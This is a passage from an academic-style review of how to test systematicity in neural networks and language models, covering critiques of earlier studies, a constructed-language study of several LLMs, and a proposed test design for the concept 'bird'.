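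A further defence of the network is that people might fail on the new queries too. Neither Goodale and Mascarenhas nor Willkomm and colleagues tested people on them, and Willkomm and colleagues accept that this leaves open whether the network's errors are human-like. Even a perfect match with people would not answer the 1988 argument, because an answer must explain why a system is systematic as well as show that it is. The critiques do show that the network's high score came from a narrower ability than the score suggested. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which are vastly bigger and learn from very different text.

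### Why a concept is harder to test than an artificial rule

Lake and Baroni's critics could write down every rule and inspect all the training data. Systematicity is harder to test in a pretrained language model because nobody can do this for words such as "bird" or "not".

The tester first has to decide which settings the concept should cover. A steamboat is a boat, but a jailbird is not a bird, and a plastic robin is a bird only in a loose sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves made exceptions for idioms and for words such as "good", whose contribution to meaning varies with the noun that follows. A model that fails on "jailbird" has misunderstood an idiom but may still have a sound concept of a bird. Without a principled list of settings, critics can always add another that the model fails, and defenders can dismiss it as irrelevant.

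Even an obviously relevant change of form, such as a plural or a negation, usually also changes how common or natural the sentence is, so a drop in accuracy may come from the wording. Willkomm and colleagues controlled for this in their artificial languages by showing each new rule equally often. Accuracy was then 95% on new pairings of familiar rule parts, but at most 45% on rules that put the function word in a new place, took a third argument or left an argument out. In English, testers can match frequency and naturalness only approximately, using word counts and people's ratings.

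It is also hard to know what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Even a sentence as obscure as "An imaret is a building" paraphrases a dictionary entry. Invented words are safer, although "wug" and "dax" have appeared in so many published experiments that a recent model's training data probably includes both. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves, because only then do they know which positions a word has occupied in the training data.

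People are a natural standard of comparison, but they are inconsistent too. They disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, and the same person may answer differently in a kitchen and in a biology lesson. The baseline also depends on which people are included. Lake and Baroni left out five of their 30 recruits for missing attention checks, and discarded 13% of the remaining data because the person had not mastered the examples. This is sensible for measuring what people can do, but the resulting 80.7% describes attentive people who had learned the material. For a hypernymy test, it would help if each person answered every form of a question, since pooled answers don't show how often individuals contradict themselves.

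How many failures should count against a model depends on this baseline. Suppose a person knows that robins are birds but slips on 5% of questions at random. The chance of getting five forms of the question right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77,$$

and the chance of a perfect score on 20 birds in five forms each is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A demand for perfection would therefore fail almost everyone. The kind of error may be more informative than the number. Woydt and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow from a wrong assumption that the model applies throughout, from errors without any such pattern. Someone who thinks that bats are birds will say so in the singular and the plural, and will deny that bats are mammals. Calling a car a vehicle but cars trees, as BERT did, follows from no belief that anyone could state.

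Finally, a weak test can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, or hide one it has. Vegner and colleagues give an example of the first problem from research in which animals had to match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair. Some animals appeared to grasp "same" and "different", but they were responding to how varied the items in a set were. Similarly, BERT-large appeared sensitive to negation, but adding "very" affected its answers nearly as much as adding "not". The COGS test, in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, shows the second problem. When researchers rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

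According to Vegner and colleagues, a failure on a sound test is still ambiguous because one part of a system may have systematic representations that a later part does not use. Late attention layers that promote "frog" after "an animal that is not an amphibian" may be an example.

### Testing with constructed languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, addressed the problem of novelty by inventing languages whose correct sentences look unlike ordinary text. They described the rules in English and gave no sample outputs. They challenged a strong reading of "stochastic parrot", in which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does.

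The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. Llama was the only model not trained further after pretraining. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and the rules fell into three families.

**Stories.** One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second also asked for an English story but included a list of rare letter pairs. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely echo the prompt, the second and third prompts should have similar effects. The table gives the median share of the stories' letter pairs that were on the list.

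| Model | Plain story | List shown, English requested | List to be used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Including the list in the prompt had a small effect, but the effect was far larger when the instructions explained how to use it. For Llama, the difference between the second and third prompts was not statistically significant.

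**Double verbs.** The models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with "-qw". When also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar verb pairs.

The models translated sentences under about 15 rules at once in one task and 17 in another. In the easier task, every model's output was closer to the correct answer than random strings were. In the harder task, where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, the median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning occasionally produced a perfect translation.

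The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, to check whether the models might have seen them before. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts. This makes direct recall unlikely, though the search could not cover the undisclosed training data of GPT-4o and Qwen.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions from the meaning of instructions and that the strong parrot hypothesis is false. They explicitly do not claim that the models understand as people do, or that they reason. They also stress that performance fell sharply as the required output became less like familiar text, so surface patterns still constrain what the models write.

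The story and translation results support the first conclusion well, because no stored sequence of tokens would produce those outputs. But the evidence is weakest for Llama, so it supports claims about models with additional training more than claims about pretraining alone. Puzzles, codes and invented grammars are also common on the internet, and practice with them may help models produce new outputs like these.

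The study also leaves systematicity largely untested. It counted movement in the right direction as success, a lenient standard much like sensitivity to negation. It did not check whether a model that could apply a rule in one kind of sentence could also apply it in others. A follow-up could test this with a category, for instance by requiring "-qw" on every word for a bird and checking that the model adds it to "penguin" but not "bat" in questions, denials and plural sentences.

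### A test design for "bird"

A more complete test could build on Ravichander and colleagues' comparison of sentence forms. A hypothetical version would use 40 nouns of similar frequency, ten in each of four groups: typical birds such as robins, atypical birds such as penguins, typical mammals such as cows, and bird-like mammals such as various kinds of bat. The possible answers would always be "bird" and "mammal", which fit the same grammatical gaps. Each noun would appear in five sentence forms.

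| Form | Item for "penguin" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | A penguin is a kind of ___ | bird |
| Plural | Penguins are a kind of ___ | bird |
| Negated | A child had put the penguin in the wrong group, so the teacher explained that a penguin is not a kind of ___ | mammal |
| In context | The keeper weighed the penguin and put the ___ back in its enclosure | bird |
| Invented word | A brelk is a kind of penguin, and a snorve is a kind of cow. A brelk is a kind of ___ | bird |

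The child's mistake gives the teacher a reason to use a negation. The in-context item keeps the noun, so the model has to answer from learned information about penguins rather than from a word like "nest". In the invented-word items, the questions are about the brelk and the snorve equally often, and the two words appear in both orders. Three wordings of each form would give 40 × 5 × 3 = 600 items. A control version replaces "not" with "really", and a group of people also answers every item.

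"Bird" is a much commoner word than "mammal", so a model may favour it everywhere. To correct for this, the tester can compute, for each noun *n* in each form *f*,

$$s_f(n) = \log \frac{p_f(\text{bird} \mid n)}{p_f(\text{mammal} \mid n)} - m_f$$

where $m_f$ is the average of the first term over all 40 nouns. A positive score means that the model leans towards "bird" more for this noun than for most. The correction is generous, because a model could score well while still ranking "bird" first for cows, so the tester should report uncorrected accuracy as well.

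The similarity-only baseline uses fixed word vectors, which beat BERT on plurals in the earlier study. It chooses "bird" or "mammal", whichever has a vector closer to the noun's, and ignores the rest of the sentence, so it answers negated sentences the same way as singular ones. For the invented words, it compares the possible answers with all the nouns in the text together, so it cannot distinguish the brelk from the snorve and gets half of the answers right.

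Different explanations of a model's success predict different results:

| Explanation | Singular | Plural | Negated | In context | Invented word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General grasp of "bird" and "not" | high | high | high | high | high |
| Grasp of "bird" but not of "not" | high | high | low | high | high |
| Word similarity | high for typical nouns only | same as singular | low for typical nouns | same as singular | about half |
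| Stored sentences | high for common nouns | lower | low | lower | about half |

If the model does badly on only one form, the human results help to interpret the failure. A form that people also find hard is probably a poor item. If people find it easy, the tester can add a few worked examples, and a large improvement would suggest that the model had the ability but had not recognised the task. A drop on the negated form is evidence about "not" only if "really" does not cause a similar change.

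The tester should also check whether errors fall on the same nouns. Suppose a model is right about 90% of nouns in each of the five forms. The share it gets right in all five could be anywhere from 50 to 90%, and would be about 59% if errors in different forms were unrelated. A figure near 90% would mean the model gets the same nouns wrong in every form. If it calls a pipistrelle a bird, denies that it is a mammal, and classes an invented kind of pipistrelle as a bird, it has a false belief about pipistrelles but uses the concept systematically. A figure near 59% would point to random slips or to separate knowledge for each form. Repeating the test with new wordings could distinguish these two explanations, since random slips would move to other nouns.

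Establishing representational systematicity requires a causal intervention, because a large enough store of separate facts could produce the same answers as a shared representation. The tester would find the part of the model's computation that carries "a penguin is a bird" in the singular form, change "bird" to "mammal" there, and apply the same change while the model answers the other four forms. If all the answers changed to match, the forms would share a representation. If only the singular answer changed, the model would probably be relying on separate knowledge for the other forms, even if it had answered all 600 items correctly.
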